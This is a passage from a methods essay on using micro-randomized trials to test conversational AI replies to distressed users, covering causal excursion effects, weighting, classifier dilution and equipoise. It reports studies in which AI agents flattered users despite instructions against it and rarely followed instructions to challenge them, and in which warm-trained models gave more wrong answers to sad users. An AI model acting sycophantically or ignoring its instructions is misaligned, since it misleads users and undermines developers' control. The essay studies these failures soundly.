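The formula gives the average difference that a suggestion at point $t$ would make among people who are eligible then and for whom $S_t$ equals $s$, with their earlier suggestions left as the random draws produced them. The word "excursion" refers to leaving the trial's schedule for one step, either to send a suggestion or to send nothing. If $S_t$ is left empty, the effect is an average over all circumstances, including how many suggestions people have recently had.

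The effect therefore depends on the schedule. Qian and colleagues contrast a schedule that sends a suggestion every other day with one that sends four a day. People on the busier schedule may have stopped paying attention, so that one more suggestion does nothing, even though it would have worked on the quieter schedule. A developer also can't use the causal excursion effect to learn what would happen if the app always sent suggestions rather than never.

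In HeartSteps, a suggestion raised the step count over the next half hour by about 14%, or 35 steps on top of an average of 253. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate was 0.131 (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.268), so the data were just compatible with no effect. The effect declined steeply over the study. Qian and colleagues modeled it as changing in a straight line with the day of the study, and the fitted line falls from 66% on the first day to 16% halfway through and reaches zero after about four weeks. Walking suggestions accounted for most of the effect, and suggestions to move briefly had no detectable effect. A developer could reasonably conclude that walking suggestions work at first and that the app needs something else after a few weeks.

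### Weighted and centered least squares

Standard regression methods for repeated measurements, such as multilevel models, can give wrong estimates of this effect. The trouble comes from adjusting for measurements that earlier options may have influenced. For example, the number of steps someone took before a decision point may partly reflect the previous suggestion. Qian and colleagues instead use *weighted and centered least squares*, which the statistician Audrey Boruvka and others published in 2018. It chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimize

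$$
\sum_i \sum_t I_{it}\, W_{it}\, \Big\{ Y_{it} - Z_{it}^{\top}\alpha - (A_{it} - \tilde p_{it})\, S_{it}^{\top}\beta \Big\}^2 .
$$

$Z_{it}$ contains variables that help predict person $i$'s outcome, such as recent steps, and $Z_{it}^{\top}\alpha$ is the model of the outcome. The effect is $S_{it}^{\top}\beta$. If $S_{it}$ is 1, $\beta$ is the average effect over all eligible moments. The analyst chooses the reference probability $\tilde p_{it}$, which may depend only on $S_{it}$.

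The weights matter when the trial's own randomization probability, $p_{it}$, varies with the history. It might do so on purpose. A trial may send messages more often at high-risk moments, for instance, because those moments are rare. The weight is

$$
W_{it} = \frac{\tilde p_{it}}{p_{it}} \ \text{ if } A_{it}=1, \qquad W_{it} = \frac{1-\tilde p_{it}}{1-p_{it}} \ \text{ if } A_{it}=0.
$$

Suppose an assistant asks a question with probability 80% when a user's last message was distressed and 20% when it was calm, and otherwise validates. The outcome is how calm the next message is, from 0 to 10. In this invented example, a question adds one point for distressed users and nothing for calm ones. Since half of the 1,000 moments are distressed, the true average effect is 0.5. With $\tilde p$ set to ½, the data look like this:

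| Last message | Option | Moments | Average calmness of next message | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | Question | 400 | 4 | 0.625 |
| Distressed | Validation | 100 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Calm | Question | 100 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Calm | Validation | 400 | 7 | 0.625 |

The plain averages are 4.6 after a question and 6.2 after validation. Questions look worse only because the assistant mostly asked them of distressed users. After weighting, each row counts as 250 moments, and the averages become 5.5 after a question and 5.0 after validation, a difference of 0.5 in favor of questions. In HeartSteps the probability was always 60%, so every weight could be 1.

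Centering means subtracting $\tilde p_{it}$ from the treatment indicator. Its purpose is to protect the estimate from a bad model of the outcome. Nobody could write down a correct model of how many steps a person will take given up to 209 earlier decision points, let alone of what a distressed person will write next. But for any history,

$$
E\big[W_t (A_t - \tilde p_t) \mid H_t\big] = \tilde p_t (1 - \tilde p_t) - (1 - \tilde p_t)\,\tilde p_t = 0 .
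$$

Suppose the model ignores distress and predicts a calmness of 5 for everybody. Its prediction is too high for distressed users, but by the same amount whether the assistant then asks a question or validates. In the weighted data, the centered indicator is $+½$ and $-½$ equally often among these users, so the error cancels. An indicator coded 0 and 1 does not average to zero, so errors in the outcome model can bias the estimated effect. Qian and colleagues note that both codings give the same answer when the randomization probability is constant.

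This protection doesn't extend to the model of the effect itself. If the benefit of a suggestion drops sharply in the first week and then levels off, a straight line will describe it badly. Good predictors in $Z_{it}$ still help, because they reduce noise. In the guide to MRTAnalysis, a software package for these trials, adding two predictors to an analysis of artificial data resembling HeartSteps moves the estimate only from 0.157 to 0.159 and cuts the standard error from 0.062 to 0.061. The standard errors also have to account for the correlation among one person's outcomes, because two hundred moments from one person carry less information than one moment from each of two hundred people.

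### Yes-or-no outcomes and more than two options

Many proximal outcomes are yes or no, such as whether someone opens an app. Researchers then usually express the effect as a ratio of probabilities. With options numbered from 0 to $K$, the effect of option $k$ compared with option 0 is

$$
\beta_{tk}(s) = \log \frac{E[\,Y_t(\bar A_{t-1}, k) \mid I_t = 1, S_t = s\,]}{E[\,Y_t(\bar A_{t-1}, 0) \mid I_t = 1, S_t = s\,]} .
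$$

*Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) provides an estimator for binary outcomes that, like the one for step counts, does not need a correct model of the outcome without treatment. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (Lin and Qian, 2026) extends it to several treatment options by giving each its own centered indicator.

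Lin and Qian use the example of Drink Less, an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. At 8 pm every day for 30 days, the app randomized each of 349 people to a standard message, a message from a new collection, or no message. People who received no message opened the app within the hour 3.6% of the time. A standard message made this 3.62 times as likely, and a new message 3.27 times as likely. Both effects were clear, but the difference between them was not statistically significant ($p = 0.139$). Lin and Qian calculate that a similar trial would need 1,197 people to detect a difference of that size with 80% power.

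An app can stay silent, but someone who writes to an assistant expects an answer, so a trial of assistants would nearly always compare one active reply with another. Researchers would be looking for differences like the one between the two messages, which are generally smaller than the difference between sending a message and sending nothing.

Researchers have used the design with more options and with text written by language models. In the 60-day study *Personalizing digital mental health*, participants received either no message or one of six kinds of therapy-based text message each day, and rated their mood three hours later. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) randomized people daily among five ways of choosing and writing a single motivational message, some of which used a language model. Neither study randomized replies within a conversation.

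### A trial in a psychotherapy class

Stanford researchers tested a psychotherapy practice tool that comes closer to conversation. Over five weeks, 25 graduate students held spoken practice sessions with patients simulated by a language model. After each session, the system randomly picked one of four review activities. The activities varied in whether the student saw AI feedback and whether the student reflected on the whole session or on particular things they had said. When an activity combined feedback with reflection on particular statements, students compared their own words with an alternative from the AI and wrote a revised reply.

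The students completed 171 sessions. The median student went through 7 randomizations, and the range was 1 to 14. After the review, students rated on a 7-point scale whether the practice had been valuable and had given them useful insights. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* reports these causal excursion effects, with session-level reflection and no feedback as the reference:

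| Review activity | Effect on rated usefulness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Session reflection, no feedback | reference (average 4.61) | |
| Utterance reflection, no feedback | −0.55 | −2.18 to 1.08 |
| Session reflection, AI feedback | +0.05 | −0.91 to 1.02 |
| Utterance reflection, AI feedback | +1.29 | 0.29 to 2.29 |

Only the combination of feedback and utterance-level reflection helped, and it also led students to write more. Students revised 15 of the 17 replies they reconsidered after seeing AI feedback, compared with 5 of the 10 they reconsidered without it. Most of the 15 revisions mixed the student's words with the AI's, and 5 copied the AI's version. But students completed the written reflection after only 16 of 88 sessions with utterance-level questions, and after 1 of 48 with session-level questions. The +1.29 is therefore the effect of being offered the activity,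 which most students did not finish.

Because of a software fault, students did not always see the questions at 48% of the decision points in the two session-reflection conditions. The main analysis treats these points as ineligible. But the fault appeared only after randomization and only in two of the four conditions, so dropping the points could leave those conditions with an unrepresentative set of sessions. A second analysis makes a safer comparison by keeping every session in the condition it was randomized to. It gives a somewhat smaller but still positive effect of +1.00 (0.32 to 1.67).

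Missing ratings are harder to deal with, since students gave a rating after only 91 of the 171 sessions. Yu and Qian (2024), in *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials*, offer a correction for missing outcomes. It works if, apart from chance, whether a student responds depends only on the recorded history and the option drawn. If students skipped the rating when they found a review pointless, the correction would fail because that opinion wasn't recorded.

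The trial also measured what students did in their next session, using classifiers trained to recognize counseling skills. After the activity that students rated highest, their use of strong questions fell by 0.129 (0.01 to 0.25). The paper suggests that students were resisting the AI's advice and trying other approaches. Chance is at least as plausible, because the analysis was exploratory, it made three comparisons for each of four skills, and the effect's range nearly included zero. The experts who labeled a sample of transcripts to check the classifiers also agreed on strong questions only 73% of the time. Still, the result is a reason to measure what people do next as well as how useful they say an activity was.

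The trial randomized what happened after a session with a simulated patient. It did not randomize an assistant's replies to a person in need, and nobody in the conversations was at risk.

### From prompts to conversation turns

Much of the method carries over to conversations. Before each reply, software can randomly choose an option with a known probability and record it. This randomization satisfies sequential ignorability by design, and weighted and centered least squares can estimate whether asking a question makes the user's next message calmer than validating does. The estimate remains valid even if earlier replies influenced the user, because the causal excursion effect averages over those replies.

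The first difficulty is timing. The decision points in HeartSteps were about two and a half hours apart, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, so the 30-minute outcome was complete well before the next randomization. In a conversation, the next randomization may come seconds later, as soon as the user answers, so only that one message falls between the two. If researchers want to know how distressed the user is in their third message after a given reply, two more randomized replies will have come in between, and the researchers have to specify what the assistant does at those points.

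Yu and Qian define the effect for any such specification. The assistant could keep drawing at random as in the trial, which requires no further weights but includes the effects of replies that a finished product might never give. Or it could return to its ordinary reply, but then only conversations in which it happened to draw that reply both times count. With four equally likely options, that is one conversation in sixteen, and each gets sixteen times the weight, which makes the estimate much noisier. *Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) offers more efficient estimators for yes-or-no outcomes in this situation, but a window of many turns would probably still be impractical.

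Replies also depend on each other more than phone prompts do. A suggestion to walk at noon makes sense whatever the app sent that morning. An assistant that draws independently at every turn might validate a user's despair, offer a crisis line, and then go back to validating as if it had never made the offer. The effect of a question at the fourth turn would be an average over many conversations like that. A question may also feel like an interrogation after three others. Researchers can include the number of earlier questions in $S_t$, but they also need a schedule that resembles how an assistant might really behave. Qian and colleagues similarly advise that taking part in the trial should not be much more burdensome than using the final product.

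Finally, users decide when to talk and when to leave. HeartSteps scheduled the same 210 decision points for everyone, and its wristband could count steps even if the wearer ignored the phone. In the study of psychotherapy students, participants chose when to practice, so the average effects give more weight to those who practiced often. In a conversation, the assistant's reply can determine whether there is another decision point, and if the user leaves, there is no next message to score.

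Leaving out users who quit the conversation can reverse a result. Suppose an assistant asks 100 distressed users a question, and 20 leave while 60 of the remaining 80 write a calmer message. It offers validation to another 100, and 5 leave while 65 of the remaining 95 write a calmer message. The question looks better among users who reply (75% compared with 68%), but validation looks better among everyone randomized (65% compared with 60%). Counting every departure as a failure would also be wrong, because someone who closes the window may have gone to phone a friend. A trial would do better to report departures as a separate outcome and contact users afterwards.

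Departures also make it hard to compare effects across turns. In HeartSteps, the effect of suggestions probably faded because people got used to them, since the trial followed much the same people throughout. But if questions seem to help at the second turn and not at the tenth, users may have grown tired of them, or the users who benefit from them may have already left.

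## What is randomized in a conversation, and when

A developer who wants to know whether an assistant should question or validate a distressed user must first decide which part of the system to randomize. The developer could randomize the model, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts), the rule that routes some messages to a different model, an instruction for one reply, or the exact text of that reply. Trials that randomize different parts measure different effects, even if researchers describe them all as tests of "questioning".

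### From the model to the exact words

Trials that randomize the model or the system prompt compare whole assistants. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) randomized which model discussed a political issue with participants, what extra training it had received, whether it used their personal data, and which of eight persuasion strategies it followed. Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) randomized each participant again for each of ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. For each decision, the participant talked to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to be more sycophantic, or none.

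A routing rule can switch models in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a plan to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which takes longer before it answers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said that the switch is temporary and happens message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025). A trial could randomize whether the router acts on a flagged message. It would then estimate the combined effect of all differences between the two models' replies, including those unrelated to distress.

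An instruction for one reply is narrower. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp coach for physical activity that uses similar instructions. A classifier looks for cues such as self-criticism in the user's message. The software then randomly picks a way of responding, with probabilities based on how health professionals answered similar messages, and instructs the model to use it. The study compared whole versions of the coach and did not analyze these draws, but a log of the draws and their probabilities would be most of what is needed for a micro-randomized trial.

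Researchers can also compare a conversation with fixed text. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a trial with 915 American adults who had never been screened for colorectal cancer. Each participant read expert-written materials, read a single AI-generated message, talked to a chatbot, or received nothing. The message and the chatbot each raised people's stated intention to take a stool test by about 13 points out of 100, compared with 7.5 for the expert materials. The chatbot took three minutes longer than the message and had no detectable advantage over it. This can help a clinic choose between them, but it doesn't show whether some of the chatbot's turns helped while others did harm.

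For distressed users, randomizing an instruction for a single reply is probably best in most cases. The model can still fit its words to what the user has just written, and everything else about the assistant stays the same. Fixed text makes more sense for messages such as an offer of a crisis line, where the wording matters and fits many conversations. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also use steering vectors, which increase or decrease a trait such as warmth by a chosen amount.

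### Assignment, policy, message and feature

Fresh and Shin distinguish several effects that researchers studying conversations tend to conflate. Four of them matter most here. Let $m$ and $m'$ be two possible replies, and $f$ and $f'$ two levels of a feature of a reply, such as its warmth.

| Effect | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | $E[Y(z) - Y(z')]$ | What does it do to put someone in one group of the trial rather than another? |
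| Policy | $E[Y(\pi) - Y(\pi')]$ | What does it do to deploy one assistant rather than another? |
| Message | $E[Y(H_t, m) - Y(H_t, m') \mid H_t]$ | After this exact history, what does one reply do compared with another? |
| Feature | $E[Y(f) - Y(f')]$ | What does warmth do if nothing else about the reply changes? |

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that turns a conversation history into words or probabilities of words. It is more detailed than an assistant strategy, which picks an option and leaves the wording to the model. Random assignment always identifies the assignment effect. To interpret that as a policy effect, researchers must also know that everyone in a group had the same policy and that other people's conversations did not change it.

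Fresh and Shin's example of a therapist and a troll shows how much these effects can differ. Both talk to the same uncivil chatbot, but the therapist steers it toward civility and the troll makes it worse. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half the participants resemble the therapist, and their trust in democratic institutions is 70 out of 100. The other half resemble the troll, and their trust is 40. A conversation that turns uncivil lowers trust by 10 points, and this happens only when a troll talks to the uncivil chatbot.

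Average trust is then 55 in the civil group and 50 in the uncivil group, so the assignment effect is −5. A researcher might instead compare uncivil conversations with civil ones within the uncivil group. Average trust is 30 in the uncivil conversations and 70 in the civil ones, a difference of −40. Incivility lowers trust by only 10 points, and the other 30 points of difference existed before the conversations began.

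To get closer to the effect of the conversation itself, Fresh and Shin suggest using assignment as an *instrument*. The uncivil chatbot raised the share of uncivil conversations by 50 percentage points and lowered average trust by 5 points, so the estimated effect of an uncivil conversation on trust is −5 / 0.5 = −10 points. This is the correct effect for the trolls, whose conversations the assignment changed, but we can't learn from it how a therapist would react to real incivility. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot affects trust only through incivility. If its rudeness also shortens conversations, and that affects trust, the answer is wrong. It can also be wrong if some people have more civil conversations with the rude chatbot than they would with the polite one.

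### Why a "warm" reply does not isolate warmth

Suppose a computer randomly tells an assistant to reply either warmly or neutrally, and the assistant always obeys. The trial then gives a valid estimate of what the instruction does. It still may not show what warmth does, because warm replies differ from neutral ones in other ways too. Write $Y(f, b)$ for the outcome with warmth $f$ and other features $b$, such as length, accuracy and advice. The trial estimates

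$$E[Y(1, B_1)] - E[Y(0, B_0)],$$

where $B_1$ stands for the other features of the warm replies and $B_0$ for those of the neutral ones. The effect of warmth alone would require the same $B$ in both terms. Fresh and Shin call the discrepancy feature bundling, and no amount of randomization between the two kinds of reply removes it.

The other features can matter a lot. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to give warmer replies that were meant to keep the same content. The warm models' error rates on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 11.9 points higher when the user's message expressed sadness. Their replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but this explained little of the difference in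 errors. Three models trained to be cold instead did about as well as the originals or better. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), found that telling two of the models to be warm in their system prompts had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

A trial that found warm replies harmful to sad users might therefore have detected the harm of bad advice instead. Conlon and Schwardmann's sycophancy prompt has the same problem. Their ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, and the sycophantic one was 59 points more likely. The prompt also made the chatbot more flattering and agreeable in all 30 kinds of decision. The ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, and the sycophantic prompt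 weakened this effect. The randomization alone can't show how much of the weakening came from the arguments and how much from the flattery.

Researchers can reduce bundling by writing the content first. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI advice on investments, gave every group the same company evidence and the same sequence of arguments. But its personalized style still changed the length, signposting, punctuation, tone and hedging of the replies together. A trial of warmth could change less by adding a sentence of acknowledgment to one copy of a reply and a neutral sentence of the same length to another. It should use many different sentences across the trial so that the result does not depend on one awkward phrase. Fresh and Shin also discuss restricting replies to a fixed set, which makes comparisons easier but the conversation less natural.

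The same words can mean different things depending on what came before them. In Fresh and Shin's example, "I understand your concern about democratic institutions" may seem sincere after a respectful exchange but patronizing after several dismissive replies. A developer may not need to separate all this. If it plans to instruct its model to "reply warmly", it needs to know the effect of that instruction. But it should not expect the same effect from another model, whose warm replies may come with different mistakes.

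### An effect for some histories only

Randomizing a reply within the conversation avoids the problem of the therapist and the troll, since neither can influence the draw once the history is fixed. But the resulting effect, like the causal excursion effect, applies only to eligible decision points. If a trial randomizes replies only after two distressed messages in a row, it can't show how to answer someone whose first message is alarming. It also leaves out people who quit after the first reply. A different opening reply would have kept a different set of people in the conversation, so the effect depends partly on how the assistant behaved before the trial's first draw.

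Fresh and Shin suggest estimating a separate effect for each group of similar histories. Suppose a question improves users' mood by 2 points when their distress is rising and worsens it by 1 point when their distress is steady. If distress is rising in half of a service's eligible conversations, the average effect is $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = +0.5$. If it is rising in only a fifth, the average effect is $0.2 \times 2 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.4$. Two well-run trials could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same reply. Reporting the effects by group would let another developer recalculate the average for its own users, as long as the grouping captures the differences that change the effect.

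### When the model ignores its instructions

The reply a user reads can differ from the option the computer drew. The most detailed evidence comes from *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a 2027 conference that appeared in September 2026. It examines a randomized trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some talked to an agent based on GPT-4o, and others answered nearly the same questions in an online journal. In the larger of the trial's two studies, those who used the agent ended up slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful. Nepal and colleagues classified all 17,930 conversation turns using language models they had checked against human coders.

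The agent mostly followed the rules that were easiest to count. In the larger study, 72% of its replies kept to the two-sentence limit, and 98% of sessions ended as scripted. Rules about manner had much less effect. Despite an instruction not to be overly agreeable, the agent praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its turns, or about a third if brief openers such as "Great" don't count. It was also instructed to ask gently challenging questions, but it challenged people in 1.2% of its turns, compared with 1.1% in the smaller study, which had no such instruction. The agent did not follow every countable rule, though. In the smaller study, it often asked several questions at once despite an instruction to ask only one.

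The comparison of the two prompts is rough, because the studies recruited different people and even human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge. But if a trial randomized users to a prompt with or without the request for gentle challenges and got these rates, hardly anyone would receive an additional challenge. The trial would show almost no effect on users, even if challenges help or harm them, and researchers without the transcripts might conclude that challenging people makes no difference.

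The agent's behavior also varied within sessions and between people. Early in a session, 82% of its replies kept to the length limit, but after the fifteenth turn only 62% did. The share of turns with praise ranged from 24% for one participant to 73% for another. People who received more praise reported more career doubt afterwards, but this link disappeared once Nepal and colleagues adjusted for initial doubt, because people who were doubtful at the start drew more praise.

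A different link remained after that adjustment. The people the agent asked most often to settle on a goal or a plan ended up most doubtful. Nepal and colleagues consider this pressure the best explanation for the added doubt, but they acknowledge that indecision could produce both the requests and the doubt. The agent almost always asked again when someone declined to choose, so an undecided person would be asked more often and might well remain doubtful anyway. A micro-randomized trial could settle the question by randomizing, each time someone declines, whether the agent asks again or moves on. People declined 175 times in the larger study.

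A trial should therefore compare users by the option the computer drew, and separately report how often the replies carried it out. Dropping the replies that did not follow their instructions would bring back the bias that randomization removed, because a model may fail to follow an instruction more often with certain users. It is better to prevent such failures, and Nepal and colleagues recommend rules a program can check, such as at most one affirming clause per turn instead of "do not be overly agreeable". For challenges, they suggest giving a second model the sole job of supplying one counterpoint per session.

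### Memory, updates and routers

Memory can carry the effects of one option into conversations meant to test another. Li and colleagues gave each participant three versions of their coach, which differed in empathy, and switched versions every week for six weeks. The coach summarized past sessions and used the last three to choose a topic. After a switch, a less empathetic version could therefore use what a participant had confided to a more empathetic one. Researchers can erase the software's memory at each switch, but participants will still remember their earlier conversations.

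Li and colleagues recognized this carry-over and analyzed how each measure changed within a week instead of its average level. This only partly helps, because a change during the second week may be the first week's effect wearing off. They found no significant differences in the weekly changes, but the analysis included only 13 of the original 33 participants, so it could have detected only large differences. Keeping each person on one version throughout is safer for comparing whole assistants over weeks. A trial that re-randomizes people in every conversation can leave memory on, but its estimates are then averages over whatever earlier assignments left in that memory.

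Updating an assistant during a trial changes the treatment. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week randomized trial of a nutrition chatbot in which the team had to retrain the counseling model partway through. The chatbot also temporarily lost access to participants' food diaries. If an update reaches every group at once, comparisons between groups remain fair, but the result averages over two different products. If it reaches only one group, the trial no longer compares the planned treatments. Recording the model version with every reply at least lets researchers analyze the data from before and after the change separately.

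A safety router is harder to deal with because it switches models in response to what the user writes. Suppose a trial randomizes two system prompts in a product whose router switches to another model when a message seems emotional. If one prompt leads users to reveal more distress, the router will also send more of them to the other model. The trial still estimates the effect of each prompt combined with the router, but it can't show how the original model would have handled those messages. To learn that, researchers would have to randomize the router as well or turn it off, which may not be acceptable in risky conversations.

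### A classifier has to flag the conversation first

To randomize replies to users whose distress is escalating, the software must first detect the escalation. When a message arrives, a classifier processes it and the conversation history. If the classifier flags the conversation, the decision point becomes eligible for randomization, the software randomly selects an option, and the model writes its reply. All of this happens while the user waits, so the researchers cannot see how the conversation continues before deciding whether to include it in the trial.

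Suppose that 0.2% of conversations truly involve escalating risk. The classifier catches 90% of them (its *sensitivity*) and correctly passes over 99% of the others (its *specificity*). In 100,000 conversations there are 200 true cases, of which it flags 180. It also flags 1% of the other 99,800, which is 998. The share of flagged conversations that are true cases is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.002}{0.90 \times 0.002 + 0.01 \times 0.998} = \frac{180}{1{,}178} \approx 15\%.$$

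About 85% of the people in the trial would therefore not be true cases. Suppose that offering a human, compared with continuing as before, raises the share of true cases who are well a month later by 20 percentage points and has no effect on anyone else. The trial would find an average effect of $0.153 \times 20 \approx 3.1$ points. If the offer also alarms people who were never at risk and lowers the share of them who are well by 4 points, the average becomes $0.153 \times 20 - 0.847 \times 4 \approx -0.3$. The offer would look useless or slightly harmful, although it helps one true case in five.

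Both estimates are valid for what happens when the offer is made to everyone the classifier flags, which is what a company planning to use the same classifier needs to know. They are wrong only as measures of what the offer does for people at risk. Dividing 3.1 by 0.153 would recover the 20 points, but only if the offer has no effect on flagged people who are not at risk. The trial also provides no information about the 20 true cases the classifier missed, who may be the people who express their distress least directly.

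Dilution also makes a trial much larger. If about half the users are well without the offer, detecting a 20-point difference with 80% power takes about 200 true cases, which the software would find by screening roughly 110,000 conversations. Detecting the diluted difference of 3.1 points takes about 8,400 flagged users, from more than 700,000 conversations.

These figures are for a classifier that makes one judgment per conversation. If it instead checks each of 20 messages and wrongly flags 1% of them independently, it will flag $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$ of harmless conversations at least once. Even if it still caught 90% of true cases, only about 1% of the conversations it flagged would be true cases. Real errors would probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the result less extreme, but developers should still ask whether a quoted specificity refers to messages or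 to conversations.

Finer distinctions are harder still to recognize. Li and colleagues' coach uses a classifier to sort emotional cues into types, and the right type was among its top three predictions 85.3% of the time.

One remedy is a second, more careful check before the draw. If it kept 90% of the true cases and only 10% of the false ones, 162 true and about 100 false cases would remain, so 62% of the users in the trial would be true cases. This assumes the two checks don't tend to make the same mistakes. Together, the checks would leave 38 of the original 200 true cases out of the trial.

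Another remedy is to randomize everyone the classifier flags, have people review the conversations later, and estimate the effect separately for the cases the reviewers judge to be real. If the reviewers judged well, the trial would again need only about 110,000 conversations. They must read each conversation only up to the draw, without knowing which option came next, because the user's later messages may depend on the option. A direct question could lead someone to mention suicidal thoughts that would have stayed hidden after validation, so reviewers who saw the answer would confirm more cases in the group that received questions.

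### Earlier replies change who gets flagged

The same problem arises when a trial randomizes more than once. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 2,000 users to receive either validation or a question in the first reply, and a classifier looks for escalation two turns later. In each group of 1,000, 200 people are at risk and 800 are not. A month later, 30% of those at risk and 80% of the others are well in both groups. The first reply has no effect on anyone's wellbeing, but the question gets more people to talk about their troubles.

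| First reply | Flagged users at risk | Flagged users not at risk | Share of flagged users who are well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 100 | 20 | 38% |
| Question | 160 | 160 | 55% |

Among flagged users, the question seems to raise the share who are well by 17 points. But this is only because it led the classifier to flag many people who were never at risk. Across everyone who was randomized, 70% are well in both groups. In symbols, let $F(a)$ be 1 if a person would be flagged after first reply $a$. The misleading comparison is

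$$E[Y(q) \mid F(q) = 1] - E[Y(v) \mid F(v) = 1],$$

where $q$ is the question and $v$ is validation. The two averages describe different sets of people. Some users would be flagged after either reply, and comparing the replies among them would be fair, but nobody can pick them out with certainty, because each user receives only one first reply. As with users who quit, researchers should compare everyone they randomized to each first reply.

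Flagged users can still be validly randomized a second time, because they were flagged before the second draw. But as with Murphy's orderly and chaotic patients, the results can differ by first reply simply because each reply leaves a different mix of people. Suppose an offer of human help makes at-risk users 20 percentage points more likely to be well and does nothing for the others. Five in six users flagged after validation are at risk, compared with half of those flagged after a question, so the offer's average effect is about 17 points in the first group and 10 in the second. A company deciding when to make the offer should use these two averages, but they aren't evidence that validation prepares people to accept help.

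The number of flags is a poor outcome for the same reason. The question led to 320 flags and validation to 120, but the question also brought 60 more people at risk to the assistant's attention. A developer who treated flags as harm would still prefer validation. A reply that discouraged users from talking about their distress could reduce flags to almost none.

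## Which replies may be randomized: ethics, consent and monitoring

When a computer picks an assistant's replies at random, some distressed people will get the reply that turns out to be worse. Doctors who run trials have the same problem with treatments. They usually justify randomizing by *equipoise*, which means real uncertainty or disagreement among experts about which option is better. Under equipoise, nobody knowingly gives a participant inferior care.

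### Whose uncertainty counts

Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, trace how the idea changed. At first, the individual doctor had to be uncertain, so a doctor with a hunch that one treatment was better could not enroll anyone. In 1987 the ethicist Benjamin Freedman argued that the uncertainty that matters is among the community of experts. On this view, a doctor who favors one treatment may still randomize patients, as long as competent colleagues favor the other.

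In *Rejoinder*, Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) argue that equipoise doesn't require an even split of expert opinion, though people often assume it does. Suppose that 40% of experts recommend a treatment. If those experts may ethically give it to all their patients, it can't be wrong for a trial to give it to some patients by chance. Equipoise can exist even when every expert is confident, as long as they disagree. The argument seems sound, but it applies only if the minority recommends the treatment for people like the one in the trial. For example, a psychologist who generally favors validation may not favor it for a user who has just mentioned a plan to die.

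In September 2026, Heynemann and colleagues argued that equipoise suits an ordinary two-arm trial but is hard to apply to newer designs, such as trials that merge early and late phases of drug testing, add new treatments over many years, or change the allocation as results come in. For these designs they recommend using other ethical tests as well. Under one, from Franklin Miller and Howard Brody, researchers should avoid excessive risk and make sure participants know they have joined an experiment and are not receiving personalized care. Another, from Charles Weijer, sets different standards for different parts of a trial. Treatments must be in equipoise, while procedures that serve only the research, such as extra questionnaires, must carry as little risk as possible.

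Kimmelman (2026) replied in *New oncology trial designs and equipoise* that equipoise applies just as much to the new designs. In Kimmelman's version, experts must disagree about something people will act on and agree that the trial would probably settle it. When a trial moves on to a new question, experts must be uncertain about that question too, and participants should consent again.

Neither side discusses SMARTs or chatbots, but both would have researchers reassess equipoise whenever the comparison changes. In a sequential trial, the comparison changes with the participant's history. Thall applies the same idea to cancer trials, requiring that the options be equally desirable given what has happened to the patient so far.

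### Equipoise at each decision point

When the student with the exam first writes, experts could reasonably disagree about whether the assistant should validate or question what she says. After she writes that everyone would be better off without her, few would defend carrying on as before, though they might still disagree about whether the assistant should ask directly about suicide or focus on getting her to talk to a person. If she then says that she has the pills in front of her, no responsible expert would randomize whether she gets emergency help.

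Let $\mathcal{A}(h)$ be the set of options that meet an accepted standard of care after history $h$. The trial may randomize only within this set:

$$
P(A_t = a \mid H_t) = 0 \ \text{ if } a \notin \mathcal{A}(H_t), \qquad I_t = 0 \ \text{ if } |\mathcal{A}(H_t)| < 2 .
$$

The second condition makes a moment ineligible when only one option is acceptable. A panel of clinicians would have to decide what belongs in each set, perhaps along these lines:

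| What the user has disclosed | What everybody gets | What the trial could randomize |
|---|---|---|
| Stress about an exam | The assistant's ordinary safety rules | Validation or a question |
| Hopelessness, but no plan | Contact details for a crisis line | A direct question about suicide, or encouragement to talk to a person |
| Intention and means | The emergency protocol | Nothing |

Assistants' current behavior alone can't set the accepted standard, because a careless product's replies could then be justified just because it already gives them. Standards for human counselors don't automatically apply to assistants either. Experts may agree that a counselor should ask directly about suicide, but disagree about whether software should do so when it cannot hear the person's voice or call back the next day.

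The uncertainty must also be about which reply is better for the people receiving it. Heynemann and colleagues, following the philosopher Fred Gifford, distinguish whether one treatment is better for these patients from whether it produces a certain outcome more often. A developer may already know that validation produces calmer next messages, but equipoise remains if experts still disagree about which reply leaves people better off a month later.

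The replies permitted at each turn must also depend on which replies were drawn earlier, so that the assistant doesn't offer help and then go back to validating. With two options at each of six turns, there are 64 possible sequences, and an ethics committee could read an example of each. With three options at each of ten turns, there are 59,049, so the committee would have to approve rules instead, such as never withdrawing an offer of help.

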